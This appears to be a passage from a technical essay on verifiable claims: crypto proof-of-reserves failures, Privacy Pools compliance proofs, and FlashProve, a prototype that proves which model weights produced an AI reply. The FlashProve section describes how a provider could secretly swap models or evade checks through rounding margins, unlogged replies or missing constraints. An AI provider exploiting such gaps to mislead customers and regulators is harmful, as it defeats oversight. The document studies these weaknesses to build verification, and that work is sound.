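Tether replied that the CFTC had not found that its tokens ever lacked full backing, only that the reserves were not always held entirely in cash and in its own account. It added that it had never failed to redeem a token. Its reading of the order is fair, but holders had reason to care where the money was. If Bitfinex had failed in August 2017, Tether would probably have had to compete with Bitfinex's other creditors for the money.

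In February 2021, the two companies settled with New York for $18.5 million without admitting wrongdoing, and Tether agreed to publish details of its reserves every quarter for two years. The CFTC (2021) then fined Tether $41 million and noted that it had still not completed an audit.

### FTX's audits

The exchange FTX had been audited before it went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, after the misappropriation of billions of dollars in customer assets. It had two audit reports by the New York accounting firm Prager Metis, from July 2021 and April 2022. An auditor gives an opinion on a company's accounts as a whole, which is much stronger assurance than a reserve report. However, FTX wanted the audits mainly for investors and a future stock market listing, and the accounts left out customers' deposits.

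The US markets regulator, the SEC (2024), describes how this happened in its complaint against Prager Metis. FTX told customers to wire cash deposits to bank accounts belonging to Alameda Research, a trading firm that FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned. FTX left its customers' cash and crypto off its balance sheet. Prager Metis had documents showing where the cash went, but its audit plan did not include checking whether Alameda kept that cash separate from its own. The partner in charge later said he thought customers sent their cash directly "into the blockchain".

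During 2021, Alameda's debt to FTX grew from nothing to $1.2 billion, about 44% of FTX's total assets. It included two payments of exactly $400 million each to an account that Alameda used to misappropriate customers' money. The auditors accepted management's explanation that the debt came from a "treasury management agreement", along with Bankman-Fried's statement that the amount was correct. He made the statement on 2 April 2022, the day FTX issued its audited accounts.

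The SEC (2024) announced that Prager Metis had agreed to pay a $745,000 penalty over the FTX audits without admitting or denying the findings. In the order settling its case against the partner, *In the Matter of Francis Decker, CPA* (2026), the SEC found that he had been negligent. The SEC also said that after FTX collapsed, the firm's managers discovered that nobody had finalised the files for either audit.

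### Binance's bitcoin report

After FTX collapsed, other exchanges hurried to reassure their customers. Binance hired Mazars's South African branch, whose *Proof of Reserve ("POR") Report* (2022) appeared on 7 December. The work was an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, in which the accountant carries out steps agreed with the client and reports the results without giving an opinion. The report covers only bitcoin, including tokens that represent bitcoin on other blockchains, as of one second before midnight on 22 November 2022.

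Binance owed its customers 597,602 bitcoin and held 582,486, or 97% of what it owed. It had also lent about 21,860 bitcoin to other customers. Subtracting those loans from its debts leaves 575,742, and Binance held 101% of that. The Mazars report includes both percentages. The higher one is reassuring only if the loans could be recovered. Borrowers had pledged other coins as security, but Mazars took the list of those coins and their value from Binance.

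Mazars used several methods to check that Binance controlled the addresses. For some, it asked Binance to move a specific amount at a specific time, which is strong evidence. For certain busy addresses on two blockchains, it only checked whether public websites labelled them as Binance's. Mazars acknowledged in its report that these websites add labels on request, after a review that doesn't consider who holds the private keys. To check the debts, Mazars read the database scripts, relied on Binance's explanation of their settings, and watched Binance's staff run them. It then built a Merkle tree so that customers could look for their own balances.

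Mazars was open about these limits. It made no claim in the report that the procedures were appropriate, and said that further procedures might have brought other matters to light. News coverage left out much of this. Fortune's *Binance says full audit of balance sheet to be delayed* (2023) called the report an "audit" and said it showed that Binance's assets exceeded its debt, although nobody had examined its debts in any other coin. The same article quotes an accounting professor who had called the report "worthless". That seems too harsh, since Mazars had read the blockchain balances independently.

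By 16 December, Mazars had deleted the report from its website and stopped working with crypto clients, citing concerns about how the public understood such reports, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Auditing firm cuts ties with crypto clients*. Michigan Public (2022) reported that Binance looked for a replacement, but several firms turned it down, including the four largest accounting firms.

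### TrueUSD's real-time reports

A company's reserves can also get worse while it keeps its accountants and constantly publishes reports. TrueCoin launched the stablecoin TrueUSD in 2018 and hired accounting firms to provide "real-time" reports on its reserves. In its complaint against TrueCoin and a sister company, TrustToken, the SEC (2024) alleges that the reports hid a large and risky investment.

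In March 2020, an investment adviser recommended putting some of the reserves into an offshore fund that financed commodity trade, and TrueCoin agreed. The fund warned investors in its documents that they could lose most or all of their money, and it aimed to pay withdrawals only once a quarter. A report from December 2020 showed about $332.5 million in "US Dollars held in Trust Account(s)" against 302.1 million tokens. It didn't mention the fund, and a footnote said the dollar figure included cash equivalents that were easy to convert to cash.

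TrueCoin sold the business to an offshore company that month but stayed closely involved. By March 2022, the new owner had put $565 million into the fund, equal to about 37% of the tokens outstanding. The accountants' reports valued this investment at the price originally paid. In August 2022 the owner asked for as much of the money back as possible, and by October the fund had missed its payments. The report of 27 March 2023 still described the reserves as highly liquid, though about 24% of them were stuck in the fund.

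After TrueCoin left in July 2023, customers redeemed large numbers of tokens. By September 2024, more than 99% of the reserves backing the remaining tokens were in the fund, presumably because the owner had sold whatever else it could to pay the departing customers. TrueCoin and TrustToken settled for a total of about $700,000 without admitting or denying the allegations, according to Global Trade Review's *Stablecoin invested 99% of reserves in trade finance fund*.

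In March 2021, TrustToken had also claimed that other programs could "automatically verify on-chain" that each TrueUSD token had a dollar behind it. A program on a blockchain can compare a reported reserve figure with the number of tokens, but it can't check bank statements to find out whether the figure includes shares in a risky fund.

### The audit board's warning

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States. On 8 March 2023 its investor advocate's staff warned the public about these reports. They were speaking for themselves rather than for the board. The PCAOB's *Investor Advisory* (2023) says that the reports are not audits and give no "meaningful assurance". It makes five main criticisms:

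- Liabilities: the procedures probably don't cover what the company owes. This is too sweeping, because Mazars did compare Binance's bitcoin with its bitcoin debts, but it is right about Binance's other debts.
- Borrowed assets: a company can borrow coins or money for the day of the check, and a reader of the report would not know.
- The single date: the report gives no assurance about what happens afterwards. The company may spend the assets or lend them out the next day.
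- Procedures chosen by management: in an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the company decides what the accountant does, and the accountant takes no position on whether that is enough. Management can also decide whether to publish the results, and in how much detail.
- Internal controls: the report provides no assurance about how well the company is run. Until at least 2018, for instance, Tether tracked its reserves mainly in a spreadsheet that staff updated by hand.

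The staff add that such reports are not equivalent to an audit or more rigorous than one, although companies may claim otherwise. This is correct, but relying on FTX's audits would not have made its customers any safer.

### The case for a limited proof

Nic Carter, a crypto investor, answers the critics in Castle Island Ventures' *Proof of Reserves for Policymakers*. He agrees that a proof of reserves can't replace an audit, since it doesn't show that the exchange has exclusive control of the coins, keeps its keys safe or has no large hidden debts. But he argues that it makes fraud harder, and that an exchange running short of coins would soon have to stop publishing proofs, which would alert everyone. He thinks proofs of reserves would have helped prevent the collapse of FTX and two earlier exchanges, Mt. Gox and Quadriga. He also points out that audits often miss customers' coins, because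 many exchanges keep them off the balance sheet.

On borrowed assets, Carter argues that anyone could see a large loan arriving on the blockchain. He adds that frequent proofs make such loans pointless, since an exchange would have to borrow and repay every day. This is a good argument against short loans to an exchange that publishes its addresses, but it works less well if a friendly investor leaves the coins in place for months. A system like Provisions would also remove the deterrent of public visibility, because it hides the addresses. None of this helps with a stablecoin, because the transfer from Bitfinex to Tether took place between bank accounts.

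Carter expects zero-knowledge proofs to solve most of the problem of hidden debts by covering the full list of liabilities without exposing it. But as the proofs of liabilities show, someone still has to notice if a customer is missing from the list. For debts to anyone other than customers, he proposes holding customers' assets in a separate trust that other creditors can't claim.

His most debatable claim is that a dishonest exchange would probably publish nothing rather than fake a proof. Tether and TrueCoin both commissioned outside checks while misleading their customers, but they were stablecoin issuers, for which faking is easier, so they don't refute his claim about exchanges. A missing proof may also be a weaker warning than he hopes, since Crypto.com went almost four years without publishing a new one and stayed in business. His case is strongest for an exchange that publishes its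 addresses, covers all its coins and repeats the proof every few days.

### New rules for stablecoins

The United States and the European Union have since passed laws requiring stablecoin issuers to report on their reserves. The US GENIUS Act became law in July 2025 and takes effect by 18 January 2027. It limits reserves to cash, bank deposits, short-term government debt and similar assets, and largely forbids issuers from lending or pledging them. Issuers must publish the composition of their reserves every month. A registered accounting firm must examine each month-end report, and the issuer's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify it. They face criminal penalties if they knowingly certify a false report. Issuers with more than $50 billion of tokens outstanding generally also need audited annual accounts that disclose dealings with related companies.

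The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets regulation (MiCA) has applied to stablecoins since June 2024. If a token is pegged to a mix of assets or currencies, the issuer must publish the make-up of the reserve at least monthly and commission an independent audit every six months. The issuer of a token pegged to a single currency must keep at least 30% of the money it receives in separate bank accounts and the rest in safe assets. It must also commission the six-monthly audit once regulators class its token as significant.

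Under the American rules, TrueUSD's fund could not count as a reserve, and Tether could not lend $625 million to its sister company or choose the date of the check. Issuers will still know that the check falls at the end of the month, so the accountants also need to examine the days before and after it. The reserve-reporting rules in both laws apply to stablecoin issuers and don't require exchanges to prove what they owe their customers.

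### Five kinds of failure

Together, these episodes and the software fault that Hacken found in Binance's later zero-knowledge system illustrate all five ways a proof can mislead. One episode can involve several of them.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Financial example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The prover leaves out something that should count | FTX kept its customers' deposits off the balance sheet that Prager Metis audited |
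| Substitution | What the prover shows for the check is not what it relies on the rest of the time | Bitfinex moved $382 million into Tether's new account on the day of the 2017 check |
| Snapshot | The result holds only for the moment of the check | Tether sent $625 million to Bitfinex five months after the date of the law firm's check |
| Prover-chosen scope | The party under inspection decides what the inspection covers | Binance had Mazars examine only bitcoin, using procedures that Binance had agreed |
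| Implementation fault | The software proves something other than the stated claim | Binance's program did not check that prices were sensible, so it could accept customers whose debts exceeded their assets |

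## Privacy Pools and other schemes that disclose only compliance

Exchanges may also require customers to show where their coins came from, because the law forbids exchanges to handle money for sanctioned people and groups. The simplest way is to give the address that sent the coins, but anyone who knows a person's address can see every payment it has made or received. Selective disclosure avoids this by showing that a record meets a rule without revealing the record. Privacy Pools, a system on the Ethereum blockchain, applies the idea to the origin of money.

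### Tornado Cash and the sanctions

Tornado Cash, which dates from 2019, is a mixer. Many people deposit coins into a shared pool, and each later withdraws the same amount to a new address. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the person withdrawing made one of the deposits and has not already withdrawn it, without revealing which one.

Thieves also used the mixer Tornado Cash. In August 2022, the U.S. Treasury (2022) sanctioned it, saying that people had used it to launder more than $7 billion. Treasury named three thefts, including one by North Korea's Lazarus Group, that account for about $559 million of this, but did not explain how it had classed the rest as laundering. The sanctions barred Americans from using the mixer even to keep their salary private.

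Honest users of Tornado Cash had no good way to set themselves apart. They could prove that their money was clean by revealing their own deposit, but that undid the mixing. DL News described this as the most critical flaw in Tornado Cash. In 2023, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, Illum and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Blockchain Privacy and Regulatory Compliance*. In their scheme, users also prove that their deposit belongs to a set with some agreed property, such as containing no deposit known to be stolen. Buterin and his colleagues hope for a "separating equilibrium", in which honest and dishonest users behave differently and so reveal which they are.

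### Five deposits, one of them stolen

Suppose that five people each pay 1 ether, Ethereum's currency, into a pool. Deposit 2 belongs to Maya, and deposit 4 is money that a hacker stole. In the system now running, which Privacy Pools' *Core Concepts* describes, Maya gets her money out as follows:

1. Deposit: Maya's software picks two random numbers, n and s, and sends H(n, s) along with her ether. The pool's program gives the deposit a unique label and computes the commitment c = H(value, label, H(n, s)). It adds c to a Merkle tree of all deposits. Maya's address and the amount are public.
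2. Approval: the keeper of the approved list looks into where each deposit came from. It approves deposits 1, 2, 3 and 5, puts their labels into a second Merkle tree and publishes the root.
3. Proof: Maya publishes H(n) and proves in zero knowledge that she knows a value, a label, n and s that match a commitment in the first tree. The same proof shows that this label is in the second tree, that n gives the published H(n), and that she is not asking for more than the deposit holds.
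4. Withdrawal: the program checks the proof and makes sure that nobody has used this H(n) before. It then records H(n) and pays a fresh address. If Maya takes only 0.4 ether, it stores a new commitment to the remaining 0.6 under the same hidden label.

The published H(n) prevents Maya from withdrawing twice, because a second attempt would produce the same value. It doesn't identify her, since nobody else knows n. An outsider learns that the money came from deposit 1, 2, 3 or 5.

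The hacker cannot produce such a proof, because the label of deposit 4 isn't in the second tree. He can still send the ether back to the address it came from, which Privacy Pools calls a "ragequit". This transfer is public, so he keeps the money but gains no privacy.

Ameen Soleimani published an earlier design, which had no official list, in *Privacy Pools with Opt-in or Opt-out Anonymity Sets*. Users prove either that their deposit is on a list of good deposits or that it is absent from a list of bad ones, and they can choose any list. The hacker could withdraw by proving that deposit 4 is absent from an empty blocklist, which is true of every deposit. But an exchange can see which list he used and turn him away. Once the four honest users have withdrawn using the list of deposits 1, 2, 3 and 5, the fifth withdrawal must be the hacker's.

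Two countries may disagree about which deposits to accept. Kim and Bacina report that the designers' answer is for users to prove that their deposit is in the overlap between both countries' lists. If the second country rejects deposit 5, Maya can satisfy both by proving that hers is among 1, 2 and 3. She then hides among three deposits instead of four.

### Use since 2025

The company 0xbow launched Privacy Pools on 31 March 2025, with Soleimani among the people behind it (The Block, *0xbow unveils ‘Privacy Pools,’ a new blockchain privacy tool*, 2025). An appeals court had ruled in November 2024 that programs nobody can alter are not "property" under the sanctions law (Levin, McDonald and colleagues, *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*). Ten days before the launch, OFAC, the Treasury office in charge of sanctions, lifted the sanctions on Tornado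 Cash that had prompted the design (OFAC, 2025). Exchanges continued to have to avoid money from sanctioned hackers, so there was still a need for a way to prove that funds had clean origins.

The Block's *0xbow raises $3.5 million seed round for Ethereum Foundation-backed Privacy Pools project* reported that Privacy Pools had handled about $6 million for more than 1,500 users. L2BEAT's *Privacy Pools* later counted 7,830 deposits on Ethereum alone, worth $29.8 million since launch, of which $9.4 million was still in the pools. Those deposits total well under 1% of the sum Treasury attributed to Tornado Cash. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *Ethereum Foundation Links Default Wallet Privacy to User Security* reported that the foundation's software kit for wallets included Privacy Pools. The kit also included Tornado Cash, which people who dislike approved lists can use instead.

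The cryptography requires little computation. Users make the proof on a web page, and Soleimani says the list check adds almost nothing to the cost of a plain mixer. According to *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024), checking a Tornado Cash withdrawal takes a few hundred thousand units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computing work. An ordinary payment takes 21,000. Depositors of ether also pay 0xbow a 0.5% vetting fee. Most use a relayer, a service that submits the withdrawal so that they don't have to pay for gas from an address that might identify them. Relayers for the ether pool may charge up to 10%.

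Users must also trust the software and the people who can change it. The proof system needed a one-off setup with 514 contributions, and its security fails if all the contributors colluded. L2BEAT describes how to rebuild the verification keys from the published code and confirm that they match the ones on Ethereum. A match rules out secretly swapped keys, but the published code could still be missing a constraint. Any two of four keyholders can, without notice, replace the program that handles new deposits and relayed withdrawals. A malicious replacement could steal money passing through it, but the keyholders can't access money already in the pools.

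### The keeper of the list

Maya's proof shows only that her deposit is on 0xbow's list. 0xbow decides whether her money is clean by screening the depositing address under its own rules, usually within hours, and it can ask for more evidence if the money has been through Tornado Cash. An exchange that accepts Maya's proof is therefore relying on 0xbow's judgment.

There is little public evidence of how accurate 0xbow's screening is. *Privacy in Public*, by the data company Envio, counts 5,630 private withdrawals and 440 public exits on four blockchains. The main ether pool had 6 public exits for every 100 deposits, and a small pool on another chain had 78. Envio takes these exits as a sign that the screening works, but depositors can exit publicly at any time, even if 0xbow approved them. Neither Envio nor L2BEAT measures how often 0xbow approves stolen money or rejects honest people.

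The keeper also has a lot of power over users. On 11 March 2026, 0xbow posted a root that matched no deposit, which blocked all private withdrawals for two hours. The same day, it revoked its approval of all deposits in fxUSD, a dollar-pegged token, and for 13 days their owners could only withdraw publicly. L2BEAT points out that 0xbow could also publish a list containing a single deposit just before its owner withdraws, so that the proof would identify the owner. The website wouldn't show this, because its deposit count comes from 0xbow's own feed, but a careful user can download the actual list and count the entries.

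The designers' main reply is that 0xbow can take away a user's privacy but not their money, because the user can still withdraw through the public exit. Soleimani's first design went further by letting users ignore any keeper they distrusted, but 0xbow gave up that freedom when it built the working system. EthSystems' *Proof of Innocence (Association Set Proofs)* rates such schemes as moderately resistant to censorship. The rating would rise if exchanges routinely accepted several competing keepers, and fall if they insisted on one. But competition would lead users with doubtful money to look for the most lenient keeper. This is a form of prover-chosen scope, though the exchange can at least see the choice and reject it.

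### Thefts discovered too late

Suppose all four approved depositors have withdrawn everything, and the police then discover that deposit 3 was also stolen. The keeper can remove its label from the list. Privacy Pools' *ASP Layer* explains that the program checks each withdrawal against the latest list, so any money still in the pool under that label could now leave only in public. But the stolen money has already left, and only the thief knows which of the four withdrawals carried it.

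Maya could still clear herself if she has kept n and s, by making a new proof that the withdrawal with her H(n) came from deposit 1, 2 or 5. Once the other two honest users do the same, only the thief's withdrawal lacks a proof. This works only if all three have kept their secrets and take the trouble to make the new proofs. The program on Ethereum doesn't require them to, because it checks proofs only when money leaves. *Tracing bad funds through shielded pools*, a forum post, sketches a way to follow such money after the fact, but it lists strong criticisms of the idea and doesn't advocate it.

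*Ethereum Privacy*, by one of the scheme's designers, says a regulator would know that the funds do not come from "known illicit sources". This assurance does not cover thefts that nobody has reported yet. A longer wait before approval would catch more of them but would also delay honest users.

### Small crowds

A user's privacy depends on how many other people have deposited in the same pool. Envio found 2,320 different depositors in the main ether pool but only 253 in the next largest. According to L2BEAT, several pools have had fewer than ten deposits, and one has had only one. Even a flawless zero-knowledge proof would give that pool's sole depositor no privacy.

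Amounts and timing can expose users even in bigger pools. Envio looked for withdrawals that exactly matched a deposit made between one minute and two hours earlier. About 11% of withdrawals from the main ether pool matched, as did three out of eight in each of two tiny pools. Envio says a match proves nothing, since two strangers may use the same round number. An existing user can also create a false trail by withdrawing the same amount a newcomer has just deposited. This is a fair argument against convicting someone on such evidence, but an investigator often needs only a lead. Users are better protected if they wait a few weeks and withdraw common amounts.

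Every additional rule also divides users into smaller crowds. Tornado Cash already had separate pools for deposits of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 ether. *zkMixer* (2025) proposes a related design that would also split pools by legal requirement, and acknowledges that this reduces privacy. It argues that a handful of pools would be enough, such as one that follows the US sanctions list, which most people elsewhere would probably accept, and a stricter one for banks. That would keep the crowds large, but users worldwide would depend on the US government's decisions about whom to exclude.

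### Viewing keys and signed credentials

A viewing key lets an auditor look at the records directly. Zcash, a cryptocurrency that can hide senders, recipients and amounts, gives each private account separate keys for spending and reading. The owner can give an auditor the reading key without putting the coins at risk. Because the auditor sees the actual payments, they can apply any rule to them, including one devised after the payments were made, without having to trust whoever keeps a list.

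A viewing key also shows the auditor everything else in the account. The owner can't take the key back, and has to move to a new account to keep later payments private. If a government collected everyone's keys, it would hold the whole country's payment history. *Ethereum Privacy* objects to any such central store because it could leak or officials could abuse it, and gives this as a reason for developing Privacy Pools. A viewing key also covers only one account, so a person with two accounts can share the key to the one without suspicious payments and conceal the other.

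Signed digital credentials reveal much less. The EU identity wallet, a phone app that every member state must offer, lets its owner prove to a shop that they are over 18 without giving a name or date of birth. In the common format, the issuer, such as a national population register, hashes each attribute together with its own random string and signs the list of hashes. The owner reveals the entry "over 18: yes" and its random string. The shop hashes them together, finds the result on the list and checks the issuer's signature. Two shops could compare lists and recognise the same customer, so issuers can supply a batch of single-use credentials, each with different random strings.

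If the register has the wrong year of birth for a 16-year-old, the signature on their proof of age is still valid and the shop sells them the wine. The usual remedies are expiry dates and revocation. EthSystems' *Building Compliant Shielded Pools on Ethereum* applies both to signed statements about the users of a payment pool. It notes that an expiry date can't cancel a statement already in circulation. The people in charge can do so by revoking a compromised issuer from a given day, but this also invalidates all the correct statements it signed. These measures limit how long an error lasts only if somebody notices it.

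### What this means for AI labs

An AI lab could use the same mathematics to prove that every document in a committed training set is on a list of licensed works. The regulator would learn that each hidden entry is on somebody's list, as an exchange does from Maya's proof. Maya's case is easier because Ethereum records every deposit publicly, and only the judgement about a deposit's origin depends on 0xbow. A lab writes its own records, so someone the regulator trusts would have to vouch for the list of licensed works and confirm that the committed documents are exactly the ones the lab trained on. Otherwise, the proof would show only that the lab's own account of its training follows the rule.

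## FlashProve: proving which model gave an answer

A customer who sends a prompt to an AI company gets text back, with no reliable way to tell which model wrote it. The company could quietly use a cheaper model than the one it advertises. So could a routing service, which passes customers' requests on to several companies, and an attacker who broke into the server could change the reply on its way out. Outside evaluators have a related problem, because the model they test may not be the one that the public gets. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system with which a provider can prove that a particular set of weights produced a particular reply, without revealing the weights. (Inference is the engineers' word for running a trained model.)

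Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with researchers from the universities EPFL and MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare, and released the code on open terms in November 2026. It is a research prototype. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that there are no plans to deploy it at Anthropic or any other lab.

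### Why checking costs less than computing

Small numbers make it easier to follow Freivalds's test, which checks a product of matrices without recomputing it. Suppose a prover claims that A times B is C, where

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

and each inner bracket is a row. The verifier picks random numbers, say r = (1, 2), and tests whether A(Br) = Cr:

1. Br = (5·1 + 6·2, 7·1 + 8·2) = (17, 23)
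2. A(Br) = (1·17 + 2·23, 3·17 + 4·23) = (63, 143)
3. Cr = (19·1 + 22·2, 43·1 + 50·2) = (63, 143)

The two results match. If the prover had written 51 instead of 50, Cr would have been (63, 145) and the verifier would have rejected the claim.

A prover that knew r before fixing C could cheat by changing the bottom row of C to (45, 49), which is wrong but still gives 45 + 98 = 143. With r = (1, 3), the true row gives 193 and the false one gives 192, so the check would catch the change.

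With matrices this small, the test takes more multiplications than computing C does (12 instead of 8). It saves work on large matrices, but the verifier still has to read every entry of A and B, and in a language model one of those matrices holds the secret weights. Even if the lab were willing to share them, a customer with a laptop could not process 400 billion numbers.

### Sumcheck

Sumcheck, a protocol that Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised around 1990, removes most of that reading. It lets a prover convince a verifier of the value of a long sum even though the verifier reads almost none of the terms. Every entry in a matrix product is a sum. The bottom right entry of C, for example, is 3·6 + 4·8 = 50.

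To use sumcheck, the prover turns each list of numbers into a formula. The line a(x) = 3 + x gives 3 at x = 0 and 4 at x = 1, so it contains the bottom row of A. The line b(x) = 6 + 2x contains the right-hand column of B in the same way. Their product is

g(x) = (3 + x)(6 + 2x) = 18 + 12x + 2x²

and the entry of C is g(0) + g(1). The protocol then runs as follows:

1. The prover claims that the entry is 50 and sends the three coefficients of g: 18, 12 and 2.
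2. The verifier works out g(0) + g(1) = 18 + 32 = 50, which agrees with the claim.
3. The verifier picks a random number, say 5, and computes g(5) = 18 + 60 + 50 = 128.
4. The verifier checks that a(5) · b(5) gives the same number: 8 · 16 = 128.

A prover who claims 51 has to send a different polynomial in step 1, because the real one's values at 0 and 1 add up to 50. The prover might send 18 + 13x + 2x², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 51. At 5, however, this polynomial gives 133 instead of 128. Two different polynomials of this degree agree at two points at most, and a real verifier picks from so many numbers that its chance of picking one of those points is negligible.

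Sumcheck saves little work on a sum of two terms but a lot on a long one. For a row of 8,192 entries, the prover numbers the entries in binary and gives each of the 13 binary digits its own variable. In each round, the prover sends a short polynomial, and the verifier checks it as in step 2 and replaces one digit's variable with a random number, which halves the number of terms. After 13 rounds, the verifier needs only one value of a and one value of b. A similar random combination lets the prover cover all the entries of C at once.

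If *a* comes from the weights, the verifier cannot compute its value, so the prover supplies it with a proof that it is consistent with the committed weights. Xiezhi similarly opens a committed list of balances at one position. Extra randomness hides the weights, as in other zero-knowledge systems.

A language model passes its data through dozens of layers, each using the output of the one before. In 2008 Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum published GKR, a way of chaining sumchecks together. It starts from a claim about the final output, reduces it to a claim about the layer before, and repeats this until it reaches the input, which the verifier already knows. Shahabi argues in *GKR for LLM Inference Proving* that this suits neural networks much better than older proof systems, which often handled so many layers poorly.

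### Steps other than multiplication

Sumcheck works on formulas made of additions and multiplications. Language models also take maximums, divide, round and compute exponentials, and a proof system has to express each of these in a form it can check.

One common step replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others alone. If the input is x and the claimed output is y, the prover shows that y is not negative, that y − x is not negative, and that

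y(y − x) = 0

For x = 5, only y = 5 passes. If y were 0, y − x would be negative, and if y were 7, the product would be 14. For x = −3, only y = 0 passes. The prover shows that a hidden number is not negative by splitting it into binary digits, as an exchange does with customers' balances.

For division and rounding, the prover supplies the answer and the verifier checks it by multiplying. To show that 17 divided by 5 is 3 when rounded down, the prover gives the remainder 2, and the verifier checks that 17 = 5·3 + 2 and that 2 lies between 0 and 4.

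Exponentials are harder, so designers often use tables. If the input can take only 65,536 values, the designer calculates the function for each one in advance. The prover then shows that every input-output pair in its computation appears in the table. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) describes a system, ZK-DeepSeek, with separate proofs for three such functions, including softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to one.

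These steps are a small part of the arithmetic when a model runs normally, but a large part of the work of proving that run. A programmer can also most easily leave something out here. For example, if the system didn't check that the remainder is below 5, the prover could claim that 17 divided by 5 is 2, with a remainder of 7.

### Exact proofs and approximate chips

Proof systems calculate exactly, with whole numbers modulo a prime. But labs run their models on graphics processors (GPUs), which mostly use floating-point numbers. These have a limited number of digits, so the GPU rounds after each operation, and the order of operations can change the result.

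If a chip kept only three significant digits, its result for 1,000 + 4 + 4 would depend on the order of addition, even if it was working correctly. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of small units, and the split can depend on how many customers' requests it is handling at the time.

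These small differences can change the answer a customer gets. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and if two scores are almost equal, a rounding difference can change which one is higher and therefore which token the model picks. Every later token depends on that choice. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial models give varying answers to the same prompt even when they are set to pick the highest-scoring token every time.

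A zero-knowledge proof needs one correct answer, so FlashProve works with a version of the model that uses only integers. This requires quantisation, which stores each weight as a small integer multiple of a shared scale. With a scale of 0.05, for example, a weight of −0.37 is stored as −7, which stands for −0.35. The FlashProve tests used public weights that others had already quantised to 4 bits, so each weight had 16 possible values. The team then converted the rest of the model to integers.

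The proof is therefore about the integer model. If a provider answers customers with a floating-point version, the two models will usually produce the same output, but when they don't, an honest provider cannot prove its reply. It could avoid this by serving the integer model, if customers accept any loss of quality. Alternatively, the verifier could accept any token whose score is close to the highest. That would let honest providers pass, but would also let a dishonest one choose among the nearly tied tokens, or use a slightly different model whose tokens mostly fall within the margin.

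### Commit, prove and verify

The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 400 billion weights that Meta has made available for anyone to download. The most detailed press account of the technical report is by 孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*. The process has four steps:

1. Commit: the provider encodes the weights and publishes a commitment to them. This takes about 39 minutes, and the provider keeps a file of about 2.15 GB for later use.
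2. Answer: the provider runs the model and replies to the customer at normal speed, and saves the prompt and the reply.
3. Prove: a separate machine runs the integer model on the saved text. It records the matrix products, roundings and other operations, and makes a proof that they follow from the committed weights and lead to the reply.
4. Verify: the customer runs a checking program on the commitment, the prompt, the reply and the proof.

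According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. The customer downloads about 6.5 MB once for the commitment, then a proof of about 19 MB for each request, which is thousands of times larger than the request's few kilobytes of text. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one, without a GPU. At the single-thread rate, a regulator could check about 4,000 proofs a day on an ordinary desktop computer.

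Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so proving its answers takes much less computation than its size suggests. Many of its layers contain 128 alternative blocks of weights, called experts. For each token, a small router scores the experts and selects one. A shared block also processes every token. Only about 17 billion of the 400 billion weights are active for any one token, and FlashProve's work grows with the number of active weights. The proof also has to show that the routing was computed correctly, because otherwise a provider could send every token to whichever expert it preferred. The proof doesn't reveal which experts the model used.

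The prover needs one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. The weights take up about 232 GB, so the machine keeps them in ordinary memory and moves them to the GPU a section at a time. A larger model would need more ordinary memory, and probably more time, though nobody has published a test of FlashProve on one.

FlashProve keeps the weights, the intermediate results and the choice of experts private, but 孙 notes that it doesn't hide the architecture. The checking program needs the number and size of the layers to determine which computation it is checking. A lab that treats its architecture as a trade secret would have to disclose it, at least to the regulator.

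### What the speed figures mean

FlashProve's headline speed is about 110 tokens a second on one H100, counting every token in the window of text that the model processes, most of which may belong to the prompt. Each request in the tests had a window of 1,024 tokens. A single request took about 58 seconds to prove, or 17.6 tokens a second. A batch of 24 took about 223 seconds, or a little over nine seconds of GPU time per request, because the requests share some of the work of checking the weights against the commitment. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that batches of 64 reached 123 tokens a second but were unreliable on GPUs with 80 GB of memory.

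In the main test, each proof confirmed only that the committed model gave the highest score to the first token after the prompt. There was no measurable difference in time when proofs covered every token of a reply. A language model that reads a finished text in one pass scores the next token at every position, so the prover has already done nearly all the work needed to check the whole reply. Counting only reply tokens, the system checked about 39 a second.

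The single pass is also why FlashProve makes its proofs after the model has written its reply. The model has to finish each token before it can start the next, but once the text exists, the prover can handle all the positions together.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that Anthropic puts the overhead of proving at 70 to 95 times the GPU time of running the model normally. The comparison is with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, on eight H100s. Per GPU, proving took about 72 times as long in the batch comparison and about 94 times as long at the heaviest load tested. But 孙 says the 72-fold figure refers to the stage in which vLLM reads its input. Writing a reply one token at a time uses additional GPU time, so the overhead on a whole conversation should be lower.

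Even so, no company is likely to spend this much GPU time proving every reply, and a regulator wouldn't need it to. The provider could commit to a log of all its replies in a Merkle tree, and the regulator could pick some at random and ask for proofs. If the provider had used the wrong model for 5% of the replies in the log, 100 random checks would have a 99.4% chance of catching it. Proving those 100 replies would take about 15 minutes on one H100. Proving one reply in a thousand would add 7 to 9% to the GPU time in Anthropic's comparison.

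The regulator has to choose which replies need proofs after the provider has committed to the log, and has to count a missing proof as a failure. The provider might also leave replies out of the log, but customers have copies of the replies they received and can help by checking that the log includes them. If the provider signs each reply when it sends it, the customer can also prove that a reply missing from the log is genuine.

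### How the cost has fallen

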